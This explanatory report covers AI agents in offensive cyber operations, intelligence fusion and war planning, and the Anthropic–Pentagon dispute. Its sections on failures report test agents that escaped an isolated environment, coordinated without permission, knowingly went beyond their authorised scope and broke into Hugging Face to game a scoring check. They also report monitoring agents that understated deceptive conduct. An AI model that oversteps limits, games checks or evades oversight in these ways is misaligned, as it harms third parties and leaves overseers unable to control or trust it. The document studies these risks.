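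The companies can propose operations as well as follow orders. They may sign commercial agreements with other businesses and base proposals on the threat information those businesses share. For example, a bank that has lost money to a fraud ring could pass what it knows to a participating company, which could then propose an attack on the ring. The directors can reject proposals, but the companies will largely determine which ones reach them. This gives private firms influence over the choice of targets, which commanders usually make in the military chain of command.

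The memorandum sets several limits:

- The two directors must review every proposed operation and approve it in writing before the company acts.
- They may not approve an operation that is likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or that would amount to a use of force or an armed attack under international law.
- A company must stop and notify the government if it finds that it has exceeded its approval, for instance by hitting a computer in the United States.
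- The government vets each company, reviews it at least once a year and may require a bond of at least $1 million, which the company forfeits if it breaks its contract.

The definition of a target is looser than these limits suggest. It excludes groups that are part of a foreign government or "wholly operated" under its direction, so a gang that works for a state only some of the time still qualifies. Officials must also assume that a group is independent unless clear intelligence shows otherwise. If the intelligence is poor, a company could attack a foreign state's hackers by mistake, with its own government's written approval.

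The memorandum's public text does not mention AI agents, though a classified annex may cover them. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations*, an analysis of the memorandum, notes that nothing in it rules agents out, describes the administration as likely to be open to their use, and proposes safeguards in case officials bring them into the programme. A company that wants to run more operations with the same staff also has a reason to use agents.

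If companies used agents, the required written approval would give the directors less control than it appears to. The directors approve a "package" for an operation. If the package names a criminal group and an objective, and an agent chooses the route, the tools and when to stop, the directors have approved few of the decisions that determine the damage. A more detailed package would limit the agent more but take longer to write and review. The memorandum also directs the government's coordinating centre to use automation to streamline the programme where appropriate, which could include how officials process the packages.

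Much depends on the operating procedures, which officials had until October 11 (60 days) to produce. *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, says the memorandum lacks details that will "make or break the effort".

### The Anthropic–Pentagon dispute

Hegseth's January strategy also started a dispute over who may limit how a model is used. It required officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". On February 24, Hegseth met the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and demanded that Anthropic accept all lawful uses by February 27. Anthropic refused on February 26. *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*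 (Bot Mutiny, 2026) gives this chronology from the court's opinion.

The government responded by designating Anthropic a risk to its supply chain. It also told all federal agencies to permanently stop using Anthropic's products and barred defence contractors from any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. The US District Court for the Northern District of California describes these measures in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) and says the government's record supporting them "is slim".

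The department's case was about Anthropic's reliability. Under Secretary Emil Michael cited the company's refusal to allow all lawful uses of its model and its ability to change the model's guardrails and weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. According to press reports in the court record, Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about the role of Anthropic's technology in the January 3 capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding, but it made Michael worry that the company might disable its software.

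Anthropic answered that it had no back door or remote "kill switch". Its lawyer argued in court that a government that dislikes a model's terms can decline to buy it, as Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports. The lawyer said the department had instead chosen a label it typically reserves for companies from adversary countries. Anthropic also claimed that the government was punishing it for its opinions.

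Because the government had used two different laws, two courts heard the dispute. The California court set aside one designation on August 27. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why". It reasoned that Anthropic could deny the department a function just by how it trains each new version of Claude, and that the department could not keep using an old version forever. On free speech, the majority found that the department had acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term, not because of the company's views on AI regulation.

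Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read the law as covering deliberate sabotage and deception, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of its own restrictions. She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would know it could receive the same label if it refused the secretary's demands.

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted on November 20 that the court would probably agree. Morse based this forecast on only three major cases since 2018 in which the court had overturned rulings in the executive's favour, which is limited evidence.

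The ruling settles only what the department may do under one law, so who ought to set the limits is still an open question. The department can fairly say that nobody elected Anthropic, and that a company that loosened its terms once could change them again at a bad moment. But "any lawful use" is a weaker limit than it sounds, because the department's own lawyers usually decide beforehand whether an operation is lawful, and few people outside the government can challenge their view when the operation is secret. A ban in a supplier's contract is one of the few limits the department cannot lift by itself.

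The department's own policy makes it more dependent on how developers train their models. Hegseth's strategy requires the newest models to reach the armed forces within 30 days of their public release. Developers choose what each new version will refuse and how it interprets an unclear order, and a month leaves the department little time to discover those choices. An "any lawful use" clause removes the written restrictions but does not change how the model has been trained to behave.

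### Classified networks and the reported use of Mythos

In May 2026, while the dispute with Anthropic was in court, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to Just Security, the agreements were meant to let those companies' models and other products run on classified networks, including ones for top secret operations. With several suppliers, the department is less affected when one of them refuses a particular use. The suppliers may also be less willing to refuse after seeing what happened to Anthropic.

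A month later, news reports suggested that Anthropic was helping the National Security Agency use Mythos for offensive cyber operations. The evidence is thin, as Just Security repeats the claim without saying what the model did, who approved its actions or whether it ran as an agent. The reports are at least plausible, despite the designation. The department had ordered Anthropic's products removed "as soon as practical" and within 180 days of March 6, so June fell inside the permitted period. Anthropic's two prohibitions, as worded, also do not obviously cover hacking a foreign network. If the reports are right, Anthropic, the company that fought hardest over limits, did not object in principle to offensive cyber work.

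### Whether governments are losing direction

One could conclude that companies are taking over the direction of operations from governments. Contractors may propose whom to attack, a supplier will build the ECHOTRIBBLE agents, and a few developers train the models that such systems depend on. A contrary view is that agents concentrate power in governments, because they let leaders act through fewer people. Soldiers, analysts and officials can question, delay or refuse an order, or report it to someone outside, and replacing them with agents removes those opportunities.

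The number of people needed seems to be falling. If Eubank's comparison is even roughly right, a small staff with agents could do work that once took a large unit. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, is a civilian example. Csernatoni and Pawlak report that about 17,000 people controlled its 1.5 million agent accounts, an average of nearly ninety each. They add that responsibility becomes harder to trace when so few people control so many agents.

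The Anthropic dispute supports the concentration view. The Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in an operation, as a doubtful officer or official might have done. The department treated the question as a reason to exclude the company, and an appeals court let the exclusion stand. The export-control order also supports this view, since the government could take two of the most capable models off the market at once. In both conflicts Anthropic could refuse or sue, but the government decided whether the company could keep selling.

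The department's power over its suppliers still does not give it control over AI agents. By excluding Anthropic, it moves to models trained by other companies, and it has no more say over how those models interpret an order. Having fewer intermediaries helps a leader only if the agents do what the leader intends. If they do not, the analysts and operators who might have noticed are no longer there.

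Companies are gaining influence over how operations run and, in the crime programme, over which ones officials consider. Political leaders keep the authority to start or forbid operations, and they have shown that they can punish a company that objects. So far, then, the claim that direction is leaving governments looks too broad. The people who most clearly could lose control are those between leaders and companies, such as the operator who approves a single intrusion or the tester who holds back an unfinished system, though this loss is mostly still a plan. Army Cyber Command says that people check its agents' work, and the balance would shift visibly if its board began to release agents for offensive tasks.

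## How agents shape intelligence analysis and war planning

Intelligence analysts also stand between leaders and the effects of their orders, because they choose which of many thousands of sensor readings a commander sees. Agents could take over much of this selection. The US military already uses language models in software that helps prepare its target lists, and did so in the war on Iran that began in February 2026.

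### From a heat signature to a commander's screen

A drone's thermal camera might record a warm patch at the edge of a wood just after dusk. The patch could be a vehicle, a generator or a rock still warm from the day. Software has to clean the reading, match it with others, weigh any conflicts, look for more data, rank the result and propose a response. In a fixed pipeline, designers decide how each step works before deployment. Davidovic contrasts such a pipeline with a hypothetical agent doing the work of Lattice, a platform from the defence company Anduril that combines thousands of sensors and weapons in one picture. She notes that there is no public evidence that a language model runs Lattice today.

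A pipeline cleans a sensor reading by converting it to the same coordinates and labels as every other reading, and drops it if its quality falls below a set level. An agent could instead choose what counts as noise. It might keep a poor image because the commander has asked about vehicles hidden under trees, or drop a sharp one as irrelevant.

The next step is to determine whether the warm patch and a nearby radar return are the same object. Pipelines do this with rules that engineers have tuned for each pair of sensors. An agent can also use ordinary text. In one of Davidovic's examples, a patrol's written report mentions enemy vehicles near the northern tree line around dusk. The agent connects the report with heat readings from the night before and flags a pattern that no analyst had tagged. The connection may be right, but it depends on the agent's judgment that the report and the heat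 readings are evidence of the same vehicles.

If the radar shows nothing, a pipeline falls back on its confidence scores. An agent might draw on an earlier case in which tree shade changed a vehicle's appearance, and accept a lower level of confidence than usual. This changes the standard of evidence for that one object, and the agent may not report the change.

Lattice can already recommend sending a drone when confidence is low. An agent could send the drone itself, switch to another kind of sensor, ask a person, or stop collecting. If it stops too early, nobody will see what further collection would have shown.

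A pipeline ranks objects by a list someone wrote in advance, with a missile launcher above a truck. An agent would derive the ranking from the order it was given and from its memory. An agent that rated a wood a low threat six hours ago might recall that a similar pattern came before an ambush, and move a warm patch there to the top of the list.

For the last step, a pipeline can list the aircraft in range by distance and fuel. An agent could write three options: keep watching, send a patrol or strike now. The commander then sees a symbol marked "probable vehicle", a priority and the options. The screen shows the conflicting radar data only if the agent judged it worth including.

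### Davidovic's argument

Davidovic, a researcher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo, argued in April 2026 that choices like these leave too little for human judgement to do. Her argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Agents are useful in data fusion because they take initiative, interpret unstructured information, turn a goal into sub-goals of their own, and have a memory that changes as they work.
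2. The same features move the decisive judgements from people to the system.
3. Data fusion and intelligence analysis largely explain why a force strikes one target and not another.
4. Human judgement in the kill chain serves its purpose only if it is a key part of the explanation and justification of the outcome.
5. So when these agents do data fusion for lethal operations, human judgement in that part of the kill chain no longer serves its purpose.

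The first premise is fairly safe, and the steps above illustrate it. The second needs two definitions. Normative authority, in Davidovic's usage, is the right and power to make choices that matter morally or legally. Epistemic authority is the right and duty to form the beliefs behind those choices. An agent with initiative takes over some of both when it decides whether to look again or call a person. Interpretation makes its reasons harder to see. When it splits a goal into sub-goals, it restates what the commander wanted. Its memory can make it treat differently two situations that look identical to the operator, who then can't tell whether the agent had more information or made a mistake.

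How much authority moves depends on the system's design, though. Davidovic's point that a language model interprets even the written rules applies to a rule such as "ask if the situation is unclear", but not to a lock in ordinary code that keeps a target off the list until a person confirms it. She herself recommends building parts of the system that no language model interprets. Each lock adds delay, however, and speed is the main reason for buying the agent.

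The argument depends mostly on its fourth premise, which Davidovic presents as a minimum that people can accept whether they want human judgement for the sake of safety, responsibility, dignity or stable institutions. She uses "explanation" in the everyday sense of whatever we would point to first if someone asked why a thing happened. But commanders have always relied on analysts to choose what they see, so a commander's own judgement seldom explained why a target was on the list. That arrangement still met the minimum because the analysts were people, so the argument is more about replacing analysts than about weakening commanders.

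The premise also doesn't establish that the results get worse. If an agent made fewer mistakes than the analysts it replaced, safety could improve while responsibility became harder to assign. Davidovic allows for something like this. She thinks using this type of agent in lethal data fusion cannot be justified for the foreseeable future, but she considers a ban unrealistic. She wants governments to stop relying on nominal human involvement and to invest in testing, guardrails and limits on how far removed human judgement may be from the outcome.

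### Three objections

Davidovic raises and answers three objections. One is that people exercise judgement when they develop and test an agent, and that international talks increasingly accept human control exercised before deployment. She replies that when an agent rewrites its sub-goals and updates its memory in the field, its developers' intentions no longer explain what it does.

This is convincing for a single surprising result but less so for a repeated one. If an agent misreads warm rocks every evening because its testers used only daytime footage, the testers' judgement explains the error. Testing is also a weak safeguard because success on hard tasks is weak evidence of success on easy ones. *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (Nichols, 2026) cites results from the evaluation group METR in which Claude Mythos Preview completed a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts but failed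 twice at a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved.

Nichols draws a different lesson from Davidovic. He wants armed forces to treat agents as subordinates, qualify them on real missions and hold the human commander responsible for every risk. His experience with agents comes from running dozens of them in his basement as a hobby. His proposal would settle who answers for a bad strike, but it would not resolve Davidovic's complaint, because a commander can accept responsibility for an outcome that someone or something else determined.

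Another objection is that people could supervise the agents while they work. Davidovic takes this seriously because real oversight would satisfy at least some of those who insist on human judgement. She replies that nobody could follow so many decisions in real time without another AI system. The supervisor would then be judging whether the agents were performing normally, rather than whether a given warm patch is a vehicle. Davidovic leaves open whether this kind of supervision would be enough.

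The reply is a sound objection to supervising every step, but partial oversight can still be useful. A force could have analysts pick targets at random and rebuild each one from the raw data. If one target in fifty were wrong, analysts who checked fifty would have about a 64% chance of finding at least one error (1 − 0.98⁵⁰), assuming they recognise an error when they see it. They would miss most individual mistakes, but the force could use the results to roughly estimate how often its agents are wrong.

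The third objection is that a person makes the final decision to strike. Davidovic replies by comparing that person to a prosecutor who sees only the evidence that the police officer chose to pass on. This is her best reply if the commander has only the agent's summary. It is weaker if the commander's lawyer can open the original footage, or if other people maintain a separate list of schools and hospitals. Experiments on how people treat machine advice can test whether they use such checks under pressure.

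### Maven and language models in the Iran war

The Maven Smart System is the best-documented case of language models being used in real targeting. It grew out of a Pentagon project that began in 2017. Google withdrew from the project in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took over as the main contractor.

CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that in 2024 US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed the system data from 179 sources. Computer-vision models put yellow boxes around possible targets in live video. A user can select a box, compare the available weapons by distance, time to strike and fuel, order the strike and watch the result. Much of this works more like a fixed pipeline than an agent.

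Several people handle a target along the way. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) gives the sequence:

1. A commander asks for options.
2. Intelligence staff build a database of possible targets and a list of sites not to strike.
3. A specialist matches targets with munitions.
4. A lawyer advises on the consequences.
5. Planners turn the database into a war plan.
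6. Operations staff write the orders for the units.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. In *Statement from Adm. Brad Cooper before the House Committee on Armed Services*, Cooper (2026) reported over 13,500 strikes in 38 days, or about 355 a day. Intelligence staff assemble target databases before a war as well as during it, so the first day's figure does not measure how fast anyone reviewed targets.

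Adm. Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, said on March 11 that AI had cut work that took hours or days to seconds, and that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when, according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*. He did not name the systems. In April he told reporters that "humans are always in the loop", according to The Morung Express' *US highlights AI use in Iran operations*. He did not say how long a person spent on each target or what that person could see.

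Accounts of Claude's role in Maven differ. CSIS writes that Anthropic's models had been supplying Maven's language functions. Sean Batir, a former technology chief for Maven, said such models can find patterns across thousands of detections and help analysts interpret an adversary's intentions. The Decoder cites a Washington Post report that the system suggested and ranked hundreds of targets and gave their coordinates. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) adds that Maven with Claude could produce new target lists within minutes of a damage assessment. Defense One, by contrast, describes Claude as an interface that helped Maven's other models work together and did not itself recommend targets.

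The accounts may describe different things, since the Post's "system" was Maven as a whole. Maven's older models could have proposed the targets while Claude answered questions about them. The Brennan Center mentions reports that the Pentagon also used AI to evaluate whether strikes were legal. If so, software did part of the lawyer's job, but the reports do not establish which model was used or whether the lawyer checked the result. The Soufan Center (2026) notes that the details of Claude's use are not public. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, listed intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations among the military uses his company supported. He also said that operational decisions were the military's job, not Anthropic's.

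The government later credited another model, Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI. In a sworn statement filed on June 15, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said that Maven had enabled US forces to use over 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets within 96 hours. Air Force Times reported that he called this a testament to the efficiency Grok made possible but did not explain how operators had used the model. He made the statement to help defeat a lawsuit over the gas turbines that power xAI's data centres, so he had a reason to stress Grok's importance. The statement also fits poorly with CSIS's account of Maven. The military had to acknowledge in March that it was still using Claude in the war, according to Space War's *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran*. Both models may have been in use, or Stanley may have credited Grok with the work of Maven as a whole.

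It is also unclear whether any of these models worked as an agent. Maven includes a tool for building assistants, and Palantir has demonstrated agents that read detections and suggest next steps. But no public evidence shows that, during the 38 days, an agent chose its own sources or decided when to stop looking. The Pentagon did not launch Agent Network until June. The public evidence from the campaign shows decision support on a very large scale, which falls short of the arrangement Davidovic objects to.

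American forces and at least one of their adversaries have tried such tools. CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military* reports Anthropic's finding that an Iran-linked adversary used Claude to try to target US naval forces.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a Tomahawk missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Counts of the dead range from 156 to 175, most of them children. The school was less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval base. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) describes satellite images, analysed by Amnesty International, that show the school was inside the base's perimeter until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016. The Defense Intelligence Agency apparently missed the change.

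Officials told the New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the strike on the school and spoke of "human error in wartime". Klare reports that, according to Central Command's preliminary assessment, the school ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision, but he calls AI's role in the strike unclear. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) cites media reports that blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. As of November 26, the Pentagon had not published its findings.

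The best-supported cause is an outdated record that nobody corrected. Defense One infers that the pace of targeting overwhelmed the checks. That may be true, but the inference rests on the checks having failed, which could also have happened at a slower pace. No public evidence shows that a language model selected the school, or that one received evidence of the wall and failed to account for it.

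The strike partly supports Davidovic's third premise. If the usual process applied, intelligence staff, a munitions specialist and a lawyer all took part, and the outdated record still determined the result. But the strike also shows that this can happen without an agent. An investigator can at least find an old record, read its date and ask which office should have updated it. To reconstruct why an agent relied on one source over another, the investigator would need a full log of what it read, retained and discarded.

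### From target lists to war plans

Agents can do more in planning than in target selection, because planners must turn a purpose into a sequence of actions. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, studied the 72-hour cycle that American commanders use to plan each day's air missions. CSET thinks AI decision support could shorten the cycle and reduce the staff it needs. The main obstacle is data, much of which exists only on individual units' slides and spreadsheets. A language model can read badly formatted slides that a fixed pipeline often can't, but only if the units share them.

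*A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (2026), by researchers in Brazil, describes an orchestrator with specialised agents that would serve all three of the country's armed forces. The agents would analyse situations, study what is feasible and suggest countermeasures, while people would still make the decisions with the greatest impact. The researchers have not yet built a prototype.

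Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former US official, told O'Connor that targeting systems are mainly for generating as many potential targets as possible, and do not address whether more strikes bring victory. By July, Cooper had reportedly told the White House that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted, yet in late November Iran was still attacking American forces in the region. This suggests that faster targeting leaves planners with the harder task of working out whether strikes will bring victory. It does not prove that Maven misled anyone, because the United States has had the same trouble in wars without AI.

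### The case for delegation

The best argument for using agents is that there is too much data for people to review. In 2022 the technology chief of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of its images. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, said that analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. This weakens Davidovic's comparison somewhat, because much of the data would otherwise go unreviewed, and an agent reviewing it would not displace a person's judgement.

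Agents might also reduce the number of staff needed. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an Army team of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. This compares an exercise with a war, and it measures output rather than whether the targets were the right ones. An anonymous official credited language models with a further fivefold gain in targeting speed.

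Agents might miss fewer warnings, but this is less certain. An agent with a record of what preceded the last ambush could detect signs that a tired analyst overlooks, but greater sensitivity also brings false alarms. Suppose one reading in 1,000 is a real threat, and an agent catches 95% of threats but wrongly flags 1% of harmless readings. Out of 100,000 readings, it would flag 95 real threats and 999 harmless ones, so about one alert in twelve would be real. Someone would still have to sort the alerts, because a commander who acted on every one would usually be responding to a false alarm.

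The claim that agents could reduce civilian deaths has the least evidence behind it. CSIS says that Maven can speed up decisions without a loss of rigour, but it does not compare civilian casualties with and without the system. A reduction is still possible. An agent could compare every entry in a target database with recent satellite images, and might find changes such as a new wall around a school. It could do this for 13,000 targets, which few staffs would have time to do.

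But someone has to give it that task. Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for such features and so don't get them. In his experience, civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI that only copies how people already do a task could repeat the same errors faster. Lewis thinks checking the results of strikes matters more than whether a person or a machine decides, because a force that never checks can't tell whether its tools are helping.

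## How agents go wrong when they do not know the purpose of a task

The people who start an operation usually leave some limits unwritten because those limits seem obvious to them. Staff officers and analysts can often fill them in from their own knowledge of the situation. An agent that takes over their work has only its general training, its task description and whatever it can look up, so an unwritten limit can be lost between one step and the next.

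### How a purpose gets lost

Suppose a government fears that a neighbouring state will cut off its gas supply. It wants to find out whether it will before the two begin talks next week, without causing an incident that would spoil the talks. Its intelligence agency decides to look for the answer in the neighbour's energy ministry, and an operations officer tells an AI agent to map the ministry's network by Thursday.

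This agent is an orchestrator that divides the task among sub-agents. It tells one of them to "list every system that exchanges data with the ministry". The sub-agent finds a steady connection to a company that maintains the ministry's computers and starts probing the company's systems. The company also runs the patient records of four hospitals. The probing overloads an old server, and the hospitals can't open their records for a night.

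The sub-agent followed its instruction exactly. Several facts might have stopped it, but different people held them.

| Fact | Who held it | Why it did not reach the sub-agent |
|---|---|---|
| The government wanted no incident before the talks | Political leaders and the head of the agency | The order gave a deadline but no reason for caution |
| The authorisation covered only systems that the ministry owns | The agency's lawyer | The orchestrator left it out when it wrote the subtask |
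| The company also serves hospitals | An analyst who follows the country's health sector | Nobody asked, because the task concerned energy |
| Another unit of the agency was already inside the company's network | That unit and its commander | The agency kept the unit's operation secret from other teams |
| The old server fails under heavy traffic | Engineers at the company | Nobody in the agency knew |

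The lawyer's limit would have been the easiest to pass on, since it fits in one sentence. The sub-agent might also have found out about the hospitals by itself, because companies often advertise their clients, but nobody had told it to check who else depended on a system before acting on it. Better communication within the agency would not have revealed the weak server, and only a general rule of caution around unfamiliar systems could have helped with that problem.

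Human organisations lose information in similar ways, and Tomašev and colleagues apply research on organisations to AI agents. Experienced people sometimes give incomplete instructions because they overestimate what a junior colleague knows. Subordinates also have a "zone of indifference", a range of orders they carry out without thinking them over. In current AI systems, safety training and standing instructions set the bounds of this zone, and a request to list connected systems could easily fall inside it. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to recognise when a permitted request is unclear enough that they should question it or ask a human.

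### Morris and NotPetya

Software was causing harm its authors did not intend long before AI agents existed. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a self-copying program (a worm) to demonstrate weaknesses in computer security. He tried to limit its spread by having the worm check whether each computer already had a copy and normally move on if it did. But administrators could have blocked the worm by making their machines always report a copy, so Morris had it install another one time in seven regardless. He underestimated how often the worm would run this check, and copies piled up until machines stopped working. Within a day the worm had infected thousands of computers, about a tenth of the internet at the time.

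NotPetya is closer to the hospital example. In June 2017 attackers hid this destructive program in an update to accounting software that many Ukrainian businesses used. The American and British governments attributed the attack to the Russian military. The program spread through company networks to the shipping firm Maersk, the drug maker Merck and a hospital group in Pennsylvania, and the White House put the total damage at about $10 billion. It is still unclear whether the attackers misjudged how far it would spread or did not care.

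Neither program could recognise a hospital, whereas an AI agent can, at least in principle, look up who owns a machine and stop. But an agent can also look for a way around an obstacle that would have stopped a worm, so recognising a limit helps only if the agent also respects it.

### Four failures

The agent in the ministry example could go wrong in four ways, and each has a different remedy:

- It misreads the goal. It takes "the ministry's network" to include every company that is connected to the ministry.
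- It understands the goal but pursues it beyond its limits. It recognises that the company is off limits and enters anyway, because the map would otherwise have a gap.
- It passes on a false result as fact. It guesses that a server belongs to the ministry, and the next agent receives the guess without the doubt.
- It interferes with another agent. Its probing alerts the company, which then finds and expels the agency's other unit.

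Knowing the purpose of a task would mainly help with misreading. False results have to be checked, and preventing interference between operations requires someone who can see both. An agent that knowingly exceeds its limits already has the information it needs, so more explanation may not change what it does. This last problem caused a real attack in the summer of 2026.

### The attack on Hugging Face

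In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag", as proof. OpenAI ran the agents in an environment meant to be isolated and switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. Some agents escaped onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

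OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, examine the agents' messages and written reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work alone, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR took no payment but used free computing credits, and OpenAI could redact confidential details.

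According to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers between July 11 and 13. They also copied four private code repositories and obtained some internal data and credentials. During the incident, the agents accessed four accounts at four other services (OpenAI, 2026). They also took over an application that a customer was running at the cloud company Modal. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets.

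The damage could have been worse. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Every time the agent issued a destructive command to Hugging Face's cloud systems, it asked for the command to be simulated rather than carried out.

Hugging Face fixed the weakness, rebuilt the affected servers, replaced credentials and reported the attack to law enforcement. When it went public on July 16, it did not know whose agents had attacked it. OpenAI realized on July 20 that the agents were its own, after an alert about suspicious activity in its systems. The company stopped the test, locked away the research model and later paused some training of newer models.

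OpenAI had received earlier warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board, and on June 27 staff traced suspicious activity to ExploitGym but advised that the test could continue. The leaders handling a service outage on July 5 did not realise that agents were communicating or why it mattered, because staff had not passed this decisive information on to them.

### Why the agents went on

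OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) names four patterns behind the agents' behaviour: cheating to get a better score, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission and adopting goals from one another. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI wanted to learn what its models could do, so an honest failure would have been a useful result, but the agents rarely gave up.

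The agents also had fairly clear instructions. According to METR, OpenAI had told them to use only the specified weakness and said any other approach would fail. When the attack began, more than 90% of the 533 agents then active on the board quickly joined, even though their reasoning showed they recognised it as out of scope and unethical. One wrote that the action was "arguably unauthorized" and could be risky, then added "Yet goal solution."

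So in the attack, the agents were mostly pursuing a goal beyond its limits. OpenAI found the same behavior in the research model's training. An agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp on a test website, but the website offered no way to set it. The agent took administrator control of the machine and changed its clock. Training rewarded such solutions, and the agents probed systems outside their task increasingly often as one training run went on.

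Other developers' models may have a milder form of the problem. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that all five advanced models in a UK AI Security Institute study tried to cheat on cyber tests, in 8 to 14% of runs. The institute considers these figures a lower bound. In about half of GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating runs, the model attacked a system other than its target.

The incident also involved the other three failures. Some agents dropped their own tasks and worked for what they called the "swarm". METR found that one agent had become a major coordinator, and that 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it. No human had written those assignments. Some agents gathered information for the group by running experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks.

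A false belief also spread through the board. Within hours, agents had worked out how to produce the flags. But they concluded from the published ExploitGym paper that the scoring software would also check how they had obtained the flags. They broke into Hugging Face largely to learn how to fool that check. OpenAI had never switched the check on, so the attack could not have improved their scores. GTG-1002's agents had also made false claims, but in that case human operators reviewed the results.

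The agents also obstructed one another. One group's constant status reports blocked another group's commands on the Hugging Face servers, and the first group ignored requests to pause. Just Security warns that agents with real targets could interfere with other American cyber operations or damage systems nobody meant to attack, even before considering how another state might react.

### The arithmetic of long chains

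An agent is more likely to make an error the more steps a task has. If each step succeeds with probability *p* and errors are independent, all *n* steps succeed with probability *p*ⁿ. At 99% per step, an agent completes 50 steps without an error about 61% of the time, and 200 steps about 13% of the time.

Checking greatly improves the odds if the checker makes different mistakes from the agent. If a checker catches 90% of errors and has them corrected, leaving one step in a thousand wrong, the chance of getting all 200 steps right rises to 82%. The last two rows of the table assume checkers share half of the agent's errors and never catch those.

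| Arrangement | Steps that stay wrong | All 50 steps right | All 200 steps right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checking | 1% | 61% | 13% |
| One checker, independent errors | 0.1% | 95% | 82% |
| Two checkers, independent errors | 0.01% | 99.5% | 98% |
| One checker, half of errors shared | 0.55% | 76% | 33% |
| Two checkers, half of errors shared | 0.505% | 78% | 36% |

When errors are shared, a second checker adds almost nothing. The 50% is an assumption, but shared errors are plausible because an agent and its checker may run on the same model, rely on the same summary or lack the same fact. In the ministry example, a checker with the same shortened instruction could confirm that every system on the map exchanged data with the ministry, then approve the map and miss the hospitals.

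METR ran into this problem during its own investigation, when it used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse transcripts that were too long for its researchers to read. One agent described how an attacking agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-sounding label, but did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR asked a second agent to review the case, and it suggested that the first might have overstated how serious the behaviour was, because other agents on the message board had approved it. METR had no specific evidence that either of its agents was lying, and this single case does not show how often such agreement occurs. But both of METR's agents ran on one of the models that had taken part in the attack, which is a reason to use a different model, or a person, for at least some of the checks.

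Recovering from errors matters as much as checking for them. Under the formula, a single error spoils the task, but an agent can often notice a failure and try something else. Hugging Face recorded about 17,600 actions during the attack. According to Fortune, most of them failed, but the agents still got in.

Being able to recover from mistakes helps much less with limits, because an agent that has crashed a hospital's server can't undo a night without it by trying again. If an agent respects its limits in 9,999 of every 10,000 actions, it has only about a 17% chance of completing 17,600 actions without breaking one. Persistence therefore makes an agent more likely to reach its goal but also more likely to break a limit on the way. One remedy is to enforce the most important limits outside the agent, for example with software that blocks connections to any system not on an approved list.

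### Commander's intent

Armies have long had to deal with orders that no longer fit the situation. One answer is commander's intent, a short statement of the purpose and the desired end state. Subordinates use it to decide what to do when the plan fails or they can't reach their commander. For the agent in the ministry example, it might read:

"Find out by Thursday whether the ministry plans to cut off our gas. Do not let anyone there notice, and do not harm any civilian service. If you cannot do it within these limits, stop and report that."

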